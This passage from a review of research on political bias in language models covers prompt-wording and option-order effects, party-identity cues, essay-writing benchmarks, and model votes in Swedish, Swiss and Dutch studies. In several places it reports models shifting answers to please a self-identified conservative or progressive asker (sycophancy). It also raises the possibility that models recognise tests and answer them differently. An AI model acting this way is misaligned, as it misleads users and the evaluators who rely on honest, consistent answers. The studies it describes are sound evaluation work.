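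Small changes in wording moved the scores of the two models that answered most readily. The researchers wrote ten versions of the question that introduced each statement. Mistral scored (−3.6, −5.2) when they asked for its "perspective" and (−6.0, −3.5) when they asked how it "perceives" the statement. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when they asked how it perceives the statement and (−3.2, −4.4) when they told it to state its opinion. Both gaps are larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the quiz's own website in 2020, but the quiz put the two men less than three points apart on a map 20 points wide. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant with all ten wordings.

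Finally, the researchers removed the options and had the same two models write free text, such as a blog post that took a clear stance on the statement. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither switched the other way on any statement. The researchers describe the result as a move towards right-leaning, libertarian answers.

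The one-way pattern suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the models disagree more when they write freely. Törnberg and Schimmel classed 25 of the quiz's social statements as right-wing and only 10 as left-wing, so a model that disagrees more will look more libertarian whatever its views. On economics, a left-leaning model has mostly agreed with left-wing statements, so disagreeing more often will tend to move it right. (The coding also implies that a model that always picks "strongly disagree" should look libertarian. Debevc and colleagues calculated that it would look authoritarian, and the two can't both be right about the direction.)

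Röttger and colleagues recommend that researchers make only "local" claims, about a model in a particular setting, and test every result for robustness. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) also limits its claims, presenting its results as evidence of positions on the Political Compass, not of "unconstrained political reasoning".

### Option letters and option order

Some effects of format have nothing to do with politics. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to collect facts about people's sex, income, health insurance and so on. They put the answers in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders, and measured each model's preference for the letter A:

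A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

P(A) is the average probability that the model picks the option labelled A, and k is the number of options. A model that picks A 80% of the time on two-option questions, whichever answer is labelled A, has an A-bias of 0.3. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and the bias was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Fine-tuning did not remove it.

Averaging over the different orders cancels this bias. The base models' averaged answers were close to an even spread over the options, even on questions where real people overwhelmingly give one answer, such as whether someone has given birth in the past year. A model whose answers are evenly spread will look most like whichever group has the most evenly divided opinions. This is why a model with no view looked more like Republicans than Democrats in the invented example used earlier to explain Santurkar's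 measure. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think this effect explains many reported resemblances between models and groups.

The argument is strongest against claims about which people base models resemble. Census questions are an odd test, since a language model has no sex or health insurance, but the researchers found the same pattern in surveys that earlier studies had used. The argument explains less about fine-tuned models, whose averaged answers varied more from question to question. For example, a model that gives Joe Biden an approval rating above 99% isn't spreading its answers evenly.

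Other studies from 2023 also found strong effects of order. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, found that changing the order of the options shifted the answers of two Llama 2 models by 25 and 46 points on average, while deliberate typing errors shifted them by at most 12. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, describe Colin Fraser's check of the study in which Motoki's team had ChatGPT impersonate supporters of each party. When Fraser reversed the order in which the prompt asked about the average Democrat and the average Republican, ChatGPT's own "opinions" agreed with the Republican's most of the time. This is a more serious problem for that study than the possible caricatures, because it reverses the finding. But order effects are among the easiest to remove, and several later studies that averaged over different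 orders still found left-leaning models.

### Wording, language and reasoning

The Political Compass is a convenient scale for comparing these effects because many researchers have used it. Both its axes run from −10 to +10. The figures below come from Röttger's study and from Debevc and colleagues' tests of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models.

| Change | Model | Shift in score |
|---|---|---|
| "Perspective" to "perceives" | Mistral 7B | 2.4 left, 1.7 authoritarian |
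| "Perceives" to "state your opinion" | GPT-3.5 | 1.7 left, 2.5 libertarian |
| Different language (14 tested) | Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 | often 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Reasoning mode switched on | Qwen 3 | 0.33 left |
| Told to accept each statement's premise | Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 in chat | 0.6 to 3.1 authoritarian |
| Told to take a free-market role | Gemma 3 12B | 9.7 right |
| Told to take a Marxist role | Gemma 3 12B | 4.7 left |

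The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the first two show the most extreme pair out of ten wordings, while the language figure is a more typical shift. Even so, a harmless-looking change of verb can have a larger effect than switching from English to Slovenian.

Scores varied by language, but the overall pattern stayed the same. In every language, a model playing a left-libertarian scored closer to that corner of the map than to the opposite one. Debevc and colleagues found no simple difference between widely used languages and those with less training text. They think the models apply much the same political outlook in all languages, with some drift from translation.

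Qwen has a mode in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. In this mode, its economic score was on average 0.33 points further left than without reasoning (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.56). The average social shift was smaller and could have been zero. When the prompt changed, the scores with reasoning scattered over roughly half the area of those without it. The researchers used the developer's recommended settings for each mode, and these also differed in how randomly the model chose its words, so the shift can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

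Part of the libertarian score comes from models rejecting statements that most people on the mainstream right would presumably reject too. Models normally reject the statement that "our race has many superior qualities" and one about the advantages of a one-party state, and the quiz counts each rejection as libertarian. Telling models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" raised agreement with the first by an average of 1.3 steps on a four-step scale, and had a similar effect on the second.

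### Prompts that look like tests

Political quizzes are easy to recognise as tests, so a model may answer them differently from ordinary requests. A common remedy is to insert many topics into templates based on real requests, such as "Write an essay about X". *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared such templates with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote to imitate real ones. Three human judges chose which of three prompts a real person would most likely have typed. They picked real prompts 39% of the time, Claude's 36% and the templates 25%.

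Chalkidis then gave 2,700 prompts of each kind to OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini. The prompts were requests for a piece of writing, information or an opinion, and they covered immigration, climate change, the adoption of AI and three international conflicts. Three other models rated how far each answer favored one side, on a scale from −2 to +2, with 0 as neutral.

When the prompts were meant to be neutral, the model's answers to the templates were on average 0.48 points from neutral, while its answers to the more natural prompts were 0.07 points away. On requests for information about climate change, its answers leaned towards urgent action by 1.63 points with the templates and 0.39 with the natural prompts. Chalkidis attributes the difference to the phrases inserted into the templates. The neutral phrase for climate change was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which the model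 seems to have taken as implying that the problem is serious.

Two of the six topics, climate change and the war in Ukraine, account for 85% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt. On the other four, even the templates produced answers that averaged about 0.1 points from neutral. Templates can therefore badly exaggerate a leaning, but mainly when the inserted phrase touches on something the model already favours. The study also suggests that free-text answers to neutral, natural questions may show very little leaning, at least in this model and on these topics.

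### Steering by instruction and by example

*Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) tests how far a model's political answers can be changed on purpose. The researchers wrote 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom, such as whether the state should stop subsidising art. They used the system prompt to tell each model to answer as a political consultant with a left-wing or right-wing position. Most models, including GPT-4.1, changed few of their answers. The clearest exceptions were a small Gemma model and the two smallest versions of GPT-5. Adding a list of specific policy positions to the system prompt made little difference.

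The user's message had more effect. When it included four political questions already answered from one side, the larger and newer models moved clearly towards that side, mostly on economic questions. This shift is not necessarily sycophancy, because the answered questions give a model a pattern to continue as well as a clue about the user. Switching between six languages had only subtle effects.

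Bianchi and colleagues also reversed the questions, so that "yes" became the conservative answer. Most models then shifted in unexpected directions. The researchers suspect that the models recognised the questionnaire from their training text. The examples may also have changed how readily the models say "yes", whatever the question. In either case, a large shift on only one version of the questions is poor evidence that a model has adopted an ideology.

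### When the asker says who they are

Törnberg and Schimmel changed only the person asking. They put 1,643 questions to six models from five developers, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The questions came from two quizzes, the Political Compass and the Pew Political Typology (which sorts Americans into political groups), and from the polls of Pew's American Trends Panel. The researchers then repeated both quizzes and the 500 most partisan poll questions with various one-line introductions. One was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another substituted "progressive Democrat". The experiment produced 30,990 responses.

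All six models leaned left by default. For the 30 most partisan questions, the researchers also asked the models which option the asker wanted to hear. The table shows how both results changed with the introduction.

| Introduction | Poll questions answered more like Democrats | Asker expected to want the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
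| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

On the Political Compass, five of the six models moved to the right-wing half of the scale for the conservative. GPT-5, for example, went from −1.07 to +0.47 on the scale from −2 to +2. GPT-4o was the exception, moving only from −1.12 to −0.50. Chance can't explain these changes, because most answers stayed the same when the researchers repeated the prompts.

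Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that political tests partly measure sycophancy. In their view, a bare multiple-choice question leads a model to identify the asker as a researcher, predict that researchers want left-wing answers, and give those answers. All of their evidence is weaker than it looks. It consists of the difference between the two introductions, a correlation across the six models, and the models' descriptions of what the asker wants.

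### A ceiling on the left

The conservative introduction moved the models' answers eight times as far as the progressive one on Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure. The progressive introduction may have had less effect because the models already assume that the person asking is left-wing, or because the answers were already so far left that they had little room to move.

The midpoints of the ranges in the table provide a rough check. The progressive introduction raised the share of Democratic answers from 73.5% to 89%, which is 58% of the way to 100%. The conservative introduction lowered it from 73.5% to 28.5%, which is 61% of the way to zero. The two introductions therefore had almost the same effect relative to how far the share could move in each direction.

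The figure of eight times also depends on how the researchers measured distance. They counted a leftward move only if it brought the model's answers closer to those of actual Democrats. On the invented four-option question used earlier, 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of Democrats chose options 1 to 4. A model that always picks option 1 ("strongly support") and a model that always picks option 2 ("support") are both 0.75 steps from them. If the progressive introduction moves a model from option 2 to option 1, the measure therefore shows no leftward move, although the model's distance from Republicans grows from 1.2 steps to 2.

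In the main experiment, the average leftward move was 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers averaged four runs, the distance from Democrats did not change. The conservative introduction did have a large effect, but the "eight times" ratio is unreliable because its denominator is so close to zero.

### A correlation across six models

Törnberg and Schimmel found that the models furthest left by default moved furthest right for the conservative, with a correlation of 0.80. They argue that a model with a firm ideology should resist the conservative cue, so this pattern is a sign of adaptation to the audience. But the default position is part of both quantities:

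rightward shift = position for the conservative − default position

A model that starts further left will tend to have a larger shift because of this subtraction. If the default positions and the positions the models took for the conservative were equally spread out and unrelated, the expected correlation would still be about 0.71. With only six models, a correlation of 0.80 also has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.98, so it adds almost nothing to the case.

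### What the models think the asker wants

The 75% figure has at least two explanations. A model may give a Democratic answer because it predicts that the asker wants one, or it may predict that the asker wants the answer it would give anyway. The researchers had each model name the asker's preferred option just before its own, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. They also warn that models' accounts of themselves may not match the process that produces their answers. When the models described the likely asker in their own words, the descriptions averaged 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), near the midpoint.

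In a small side experiment that tests the explanation better, the researchers introduced the asker as a student doing homework, a retiree filling in a mailed survey, or an "ordinary American". On the 30 most partisan questions, none of these introductions moved the models' average distance from Democrats by more than 0.035, while the conservative introduction moved it by 0.469. If the default leaning came mainly from tailoring answers to please an imagined academic, the retiree should have got noticeably different answers.

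Törnberg and Schimmel call the default leaning real and do not claim that it would disappear with a neutral prompt. They also point out that the Political Compass has 36 right-wing statements and 20 left-wing ones, so a tendency to agree with statements would push a model to the right, but the models still scored on the left.

Their most secure finding is that the leaning reverses easily. Some of the reversal may come from following instructions more than from sycophancy, since "As a conservative Republican" resembles the start of an instruction to play a role. The researchers accept that this probably contributes. But models also moved right, though less far, when the asker claimed to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and that introduction is hard to mistake for such an instruction. It is less clear how often the effect occurs in practice, because few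 people state their party before asking a question, and the Princeton audit of real accounts found only a slight shift towards the user's party.

### Why OpenAI found the opposite pattern

OpenAI's evaluation found that charged liberal prompts pulled models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did, which seems to contradict these results. MediaPost quotes the test's standard as "Model objectivity should be invariant to prompt slant". OpenAI varied the slant of the question and measured how far a written answer departed from objectivity, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel kept the question the same, changed who was asking, and measured which party's voters the chosen option resembled.

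A model that starts slightly left of centre and adapts equally to everyone could produce both results. In an invented example, neutrality is 0 and the model starts at −0.2. A liberal prompt moves it 0.5 to the left, to −0.7, and a conservative prompt moves it 0.5 to the right, to +0.3. On a test of objectivity, the liberal prompt leaves the model more than twice as far from neutral as the conservative prompt does. On a multiple-choice test where the same model starts close to the left-hand limit, it will appear to adapt mostly to conservatives because it has little room to move further left.

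Chalkidis found that when users' questions assumed that immigration should expand, GPT 5.4 mini moved 0.8 to 1.6 points in that direction. When the questions assumed that immigration should be restricted, the model stayed close to neutral. Equal adaptation can't easily explain this difference, because the model started near neutral on immigration and had room to move both ways. On the adoption of AI, it did adapt to both sides. In free text, a model may therefore adapt to some political views more than others, as GPT 5.4 mini adapted more to the liberal view on immigration. Chalkidis saw similar patterns in Grok 4.3, but whether this holds for other models is uncertain.

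### The Washington Post test and its replication

The most widely reported recent test of political bias also depended heavily on its prompt. Schaul's test for the Washington Post used more than two dozen political questions that Dartmouth and Stanford researchers had written for an earlier study. A system prompt told each model to write at most 30 words at a 9th-grade level (about age 14). Schaul then marked by hand whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the other 57%.

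The earlier study had used almost the same system prompt but asked for longer answers. With 30 words, a model has room for one argument or for two very short ones. A later replication removed the restrictions one after another and counted the answers that contained only left-leaning arguments:

| Test conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
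| Replication with the Post's prompt | similar | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

"Fringe" questions were those on which one side's answer had little support even in its own party, such as the Post's question about whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. The replication kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. The rule is reasonable, because rejecting wars of conquest is weak evidence that a model is left-wing. But the last row changes the questions, while the rows above it change only the instructions, so the fall from 80% to 15.8% isn't entirely an effect of prompting.

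Removing the system prompt, which contained no political instruction, cut GPT-5.5's one-sided answers by more than half. Much of this effect came from the prompt's word limit. The instruction not to give "the essay" a title may also have contributed, possibly by suggesting a kind of writing that argues for one side, but the difference was within the margin of error. By contrast, the ideological instructions that Bianchi and colleagues put in their system prompts had little effect on most models.

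The word limit can't be the whole explanation for the Post's result. Gemini had the same 30-word limit and still nearly always gave both sides. A model with no leaning that ran short of space should also drop the left-leaning argument about as often as the right-leaning one, but GPT-5.5 almost always dropped the right-leaning one. The wording of some questions encouraged this, such as one that asked whether the government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail", but it probably doesn't explain all of the imbalance.

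Counting arguments also misses a model that describes both sides and then favours one. In the replication, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 therefore graded the overall leaning of each answer to the non-fringe questions, considering its framing, quality of evidence and final recommendation. They rated 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers left of centre, though only 10.5% solidly left. They rated 81.1% of Claude's answers even-handed and 15.8% centre-left. One weakness is that the graders came from the same two companies as the models they graded, although they mostly agreed with each other and with human checks of small samples.

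In the replication, GPT-5.5 usually presented both sides of live political disputes when it had room, but about two-thirds of its answers were still somewhat left of centre. This supports a mild left-wing tendency, at least for GPT-5.5, but not the claim that ChatGPT usually gives only the left-wing case. Claude's tendency under the same conditions was much weaker.

### A tendency without a fixed position

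A model can have a consistent political leaning even if its score changes with the prompt, though such changes are often taken to show that the leaning isn't real. The largest Gemma model that Debevc and colleagues tested gave mostly left-wing and libertarian answers across hundreds of prompts, even though the wording changed its score. The smallest Gemma model's answers pointed in both directions about equally often as the prompts varied, and in a case like that it would follow that a measured leaning isn't real.

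Telling a model to be moderate may bring its score closer to the centre mostly by making its answers milder, with little change in which side they favour. When the researchers told the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist, the share of economic statements it answered with "strongly" fell from 61% to 21%, but the share of answers that pointed left fell only from 71% to 64%.

Because a model's answers are sensitive to the prompt and the person asking, one score can't be treated as its political position, the way a voter's answers are taken to show theirs. Khan and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about cultural values. GPT-5 scores about −1.1 on the Political Compass when an unidentified person gives it the quiz and +0.47 when the person claims to be a conservative Republican, and both scores accurately describe how it answers in those situations.

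## Leanings in writing tasks, advice and votes on concrete policies

The political leanings that chat models show on questionnaires only partly match those they show in tasks people give them more often, such as writing essays, explaining things or helping someone choose a party before an election. Models' writing about American politics leans left, as their questionnaire answers do. But models that lean left on a Swiss questionnaire voted more like centrists when asked to vote in Swiss referendums, and a Gemini model recommended Germany's far-right party to many more voters than a standard matching formula did.

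### How Americans rate the answers

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall used readers' own judgments to measure slant. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers in pairs, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that, across 180,126 judgments, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were biased towards Democratic views.

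*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. On the death penalty, for example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolishing it without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Readers saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with four times the slant of Google's. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

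Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence of a slant. A centrist answer may look left-wing to Republicans because it is to the left of their own views, but it should not look left-wing to Democrats for that reason.

The team later repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that readers rated every major model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and Grok as the most left-leaning. xAI had already moved many of Grok's answers to the right by then, so readers can still see a model as left-wing after such a shift.

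When the researchers told the models to be neutral, readers saw less slant, especially if they were Republicans, and rated the answers as better. The neutral answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". They could also differ in substance, as when a Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments for both positions.

### Why perceived slant is not the same as slant

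A rating depends on the reader as well as the text. Republicans saw more slant than Democrats in the same answers, so a sample with more Republicans would give every model a worse score. Readers may also mistake an accurate statement for a partisan one. The researchers think this had little effect on their results because they chose topics that are mainly about values, but Hall accepts that a correct answer can seem biased and a wrong one neutral.

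Readers can also miss slant. Someone who doesn't know the main argument against a policy won't notice that a model has left it out. An answer full of phrases like "careful consideration" may seem balanced even if it gives one side the better arguments. Readers saw less slant with the neutrality prompt, which is valuable to a company that wants their trust, but this doesn't show how much slant was left.

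The study collected its answers under an unusual system prompt. The Washington Post later reused the study's questions and most of that prompt, and *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* found that GPT-5.5 was much less one-sided without the prompt. The researchers make no claim about why the models lean. They told FOX Business, for *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that they were assessing how users perceive the models' default slant, not the companies' motives.

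Human ratings are expensive, so most other studies of free text use a model to grade it. Hall's team found that models and people often disagree about which answers are slanted. In Sakhawat and colleagues' news-rating test, models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly labelled 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones. If the models had judged articles relative to their own left-wing leanings, they should have labelled neutral articles as right-leaning.

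### Essays and blog posts on political issues

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) draws its prompts from 1.77 million opening messages in real conversations with chat models. The researchers extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", and kept the original spelling mistakes. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version (for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad"), which makes 2,490,576 possible prompts. The researchers used 1,000 of the templates to test eight models from late 2024, with five answers per prompt, and had a Llama model classify each answer as for, against, neutral or a refusal. When its labels differed from those of human annotators, the difference was usually in how strong a stance was, and almost never in which side it favoured.

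Even with neutral prompts, the models were consistent. GPT-4o mini had one majority stance on 180 of the 212 issues, and it took a side on 111 of those. Some of these positions were uncontroversial, such as opposing domestic violence. But it also wrote favourably about "the use of gender-inclusive language" and "the reduction of carbon emissions", which divide Americans. It stayed neutral on "the ethics of abortion".

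The wording of the issues may explain some of this difference, since "the reduction of carbon emissions" is one side's goal, while "the ethics of abortion" is the subject of a dispute. Chalkidis later found that inserted phrases of this kind can make a model look more one-sided than natural requests do.

To see whether the stances were partisan, the researchers compared them with the opinions of Democrats and Republicans on iSideWith, a website where volunteers vote on political questions. They could match 20 issues, and scored each group and each model as

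score = share in favour − share against

The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues. Their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. They did not always agree with Democrats, though. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly split, with a score of −0.04, while the models scored about −0.5.

On ten issues the models were more extreme than the voters of either party, but this is partly due to the scoring. A party's score is near zero if its voters disagree with one another, while a model that always wrote an essay mostly in favour, with a few caveats, would score +1. The direction of the leaning is more reliable than its size, but even the direction was measured on 20 issues that may not represent American politics as a whole.

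People can usually override the default by asking for a side. When told to, GPT-4o mini wrote consistently in favour of 167 issues and against 197, although it often added points from the other side. It was harder to make it argue against positions it favoured by default. The leaning therefore matters most to people who don't say what a text should argue.

Rozado compared models' vocabulary with speeches in the US Congress and found that all the chat models he analysed used language closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. This measure also has a weakness, because a text can use one party's vocabulary while arguing against its policies. But it does not depend on an AI grader or on readers' politics, so its agreement with the other two studies is more useful.

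### The Swedish election

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), the team that found most models in the political middle, adapted IssueBench to Sweden's September 2026 election in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 of IssueBench's templates and the same three kinds of framing, all in Swedish. A Gemini model scored each generated text from −2 (entirely against the proposal) to +2 (entirely in favour).

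For 97 of the proposals, the researchers knew the positions of all eight parties in parliament, coded as −2, −1, +1 or +2. They calculated the distance between a model and a party as the average gap between their positions. These are the distances for four of the parties, from left to right:

| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates (centre-right) | Sweden Democrats (nationalist right) |
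|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

Every model was closest to the Social Democrats, but no difference between parties was statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

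This way of measuring distance favours moderate parties. A model that always writes balanced texts has a position of 0. It is 1 point from a party that mildly supports a proposal and 2 points from one that strongly supports it, so it will look closest to whichever party has the mildest positions. GPT wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, so its place in the middle may reflect that balance more than any agreement with centrist policies.

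The prompts created a second difficulty. The researchers' example of a "neutral" prompt asks for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already invites a case in favour. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals, although the list included both higher and lower taxes, as well as leaving the EU. On average, the five models other than Grok wrote in favour of both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), which are politically opposed proposals. A model that supports every proposal it is given will also end up at a similar distance from left and right.

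The finding about Grok is more secure, because all six models received the same prompts. Grok wrote against a third legal gender (−0.46) and strongly for repealing the act (+1.92), and was more conservative than the others on both. It also supported requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the other five models averaged −0.03. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, told Chalmers University of Technology that Grok's texts contained more of Elon Musk's values. The team had prepared 540 texts for human coders to check the Gemini grader, but the coders had not finished when the paper appeared.

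### Votes in Swiss referendums

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models two Swiss tests. The first was Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps voters find candidates with similar views. He compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. In the second, nine leading models voted on 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, using text from the official information booklet. Gemini refused to vote on 98% of the referendums in the main version of the test, which left eight models.

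On Smartvote, the models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing populist SVP. On the referendums, five of the eight models agreed most with the recommendations of the Centre party. Barmettler ranked the parties from left to right and correlated this ranking with each model's agreement with them, so a negative figure means more agreement with the left. The average correlation was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referendums, and it rose for all eight models. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict how it voted on the referendums.

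The change is smaller than the two correlations suggest. Barmettler also placed models and politicians on a map based on the Smartvote answers, and there the models as a group were nearest to the Green Liberals and the Centre. The same answers therefore look left-wing in one analysis and centre-left in another. His agreement score for Smartvote is

agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference / 100²)

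where "yes" counts as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0. A model that answers "rather yes" scores 94 with a politician who says "yes", and still scores 75 with one who says "rather no". Referendums allow no such half-agreement. Barmettler points out that this should lower the scores without reversing the order of the parties, but he accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the scale from a real change in behaviour.

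Two of the models hardly looked at the politics of a proposal. Grok voted No on 94% of the referendums and Mistral on 83%, and each opposed progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Such a habit can produce agreement with a party by itself. If a model votes Yes at a rate q without regard to content, and a party recommends Yes at a rate p, their expected agreement is

agreement = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

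With Grok's q of 0.06, a party that recommends Yes on 70% of votes would get about 33% agreement, and one that recommends Yes on 30% would get about 68%. In Switzerland, left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that always votes No will seem further right than it is.

This can't explain the results for GPT-5.4 or Claude, which voted Yes about half the time, because at q = 0.5 the formula gives 50% for every party. GPT-5.4 may have remembered the results, since it matched the voters' decision on 47 of the 48 referendums. Memory would determine which party a model agrees with, because some parties are on the winning side more often than others, and in Switzerland these are usually the parties of the centre. Barmettler argues that it would not, and he found no significant difference between votes held before and after the models' release, but no model had more than eight later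 votes. DeepSeek's votes support him better. It followed the Centre's recommendation on 88% of votes but matched the voters on only 70%, so it can't simply have been recalling results.

Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when a proposal has concrete costs. However, Smartvote also covers specific policies, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs. He gave the models arguments for and against each Smartvote policy, but only a short summary in the main referendum test. When he gave Grok the whole referendum booklet, including both sides' arguments, its share of Yes votes rose from 6% to 25%.

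Language also changed some of the votes. The table shows how often five of the models voted Yes in each of Switzerland's national languages, and the share of referendums on which each model gave the same answer in every language.

| Model | German | French | Italian | Romansh | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 94% |
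| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50% |

Mistral refused 42% of the questions in Romansh, so its Romansh figure comes from only about 28 answers. Still, anyone who tested Llama only in Italian would conclude that it favours change.

### Votes on parliamentary motions

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions and compared the votes with those of the parties. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing, green and social democratic parties and least with the right. This is closer to the questionnaire results than to centrism, so concrete proposals do not always make models centrist. Rewording the instructions changed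 some votes of the smaller models but not the general pattern.

This counts against Barmettler's explanation, though not decisively. Chen and colleagues gave the models only each motion's demands, without the reasoning around them, so the prompts may have included few trade-offs. They also tested older and mostly small models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, whereas Barmettler used leading models from 2025 and early 2026. The formula for agreement applies here too, so a model that supports most motions will resemble the parties that also support most of them.

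As in Switzerland, the models looked more moderate on a map than in the agreement scores. The researchers worked out how parties' votes relate to the positions that political scientists assign them, then used this relation to place the models. On the Dutch map, the models scored about 4 to 6 on a left–right scale from 0 to 10. Chen and colleagues call this centre-left, but it is the middle of the scale. On cultural issues the models scored 5 to 6, far from the progressive parties, which scored 1 to 2. A model that votes erratically would also end up near the middle, because its votes follow no party's pattern.

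A second experiment avoids most of these problems by keeping the motion the same and changing only the party named as its author:

entity bias = % supported with the party named − % supported with no party named

If a model supports 60% of motions when no party is named and 52% when they are attributed to a certain party, its bias towards that party is −8. Most models became less supportive when the motion was attributed to a right-wing party, and GPT-4o mini did so strongly in all three countries. The content of the motion can't explain this. One exception was Llama 2, which in Spain became more supportive whichever party the researchers named.

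### Advice on which party to vote for

A model that is less likely to support motions from right-wing parties may still recommend those parties often. In Chen's experiment, the far-right PVV was one of the parties whose name reduced a model's support for a motion. But when the Dutch privacy regulator tested chatbots before the October 2025 election, they named the PVV as the best choice in 30% of cases, more often than any other party. GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats, came second with 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025).

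In February and March 2026, researchers in Denmark tested both models' own political answers and their voting advice. On a Danish candidate test, the models' answers placed them in the centre or to the left of it, near the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative. The researchers then used real candidates' answers to create fictitious voters and asked the models which party each should choose. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* reports that the models recommended the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never put the Conservatives or the centre-right party Venstre first, but a general preference for the left would not produce the frequent recommendations of the Moderates and the Liberal Alliance.

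*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the positions of 6,022 voters in Germany's 2025 federal election on taxes and public services, immigration, and climate policy, along with how important each issue was to them. The model recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of these voters, though only 15% had voted for it, and the socialist party Die Linke to less than 2%.

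The researchers compared this advice with a simple formula, which uses experts' judgments of where the parties stand:

match = −(sum over the issues of importance × distance between voter and party)

The best match is the party whose figure is closest to zero. The formula matched 19% of voters with the AfD and 5% with Die Linke. Gemini's recommendation was the same as the formula's for almost 70% of voters, and most of its extra AfD recommendations went to voters the formula had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the free-market FDP.

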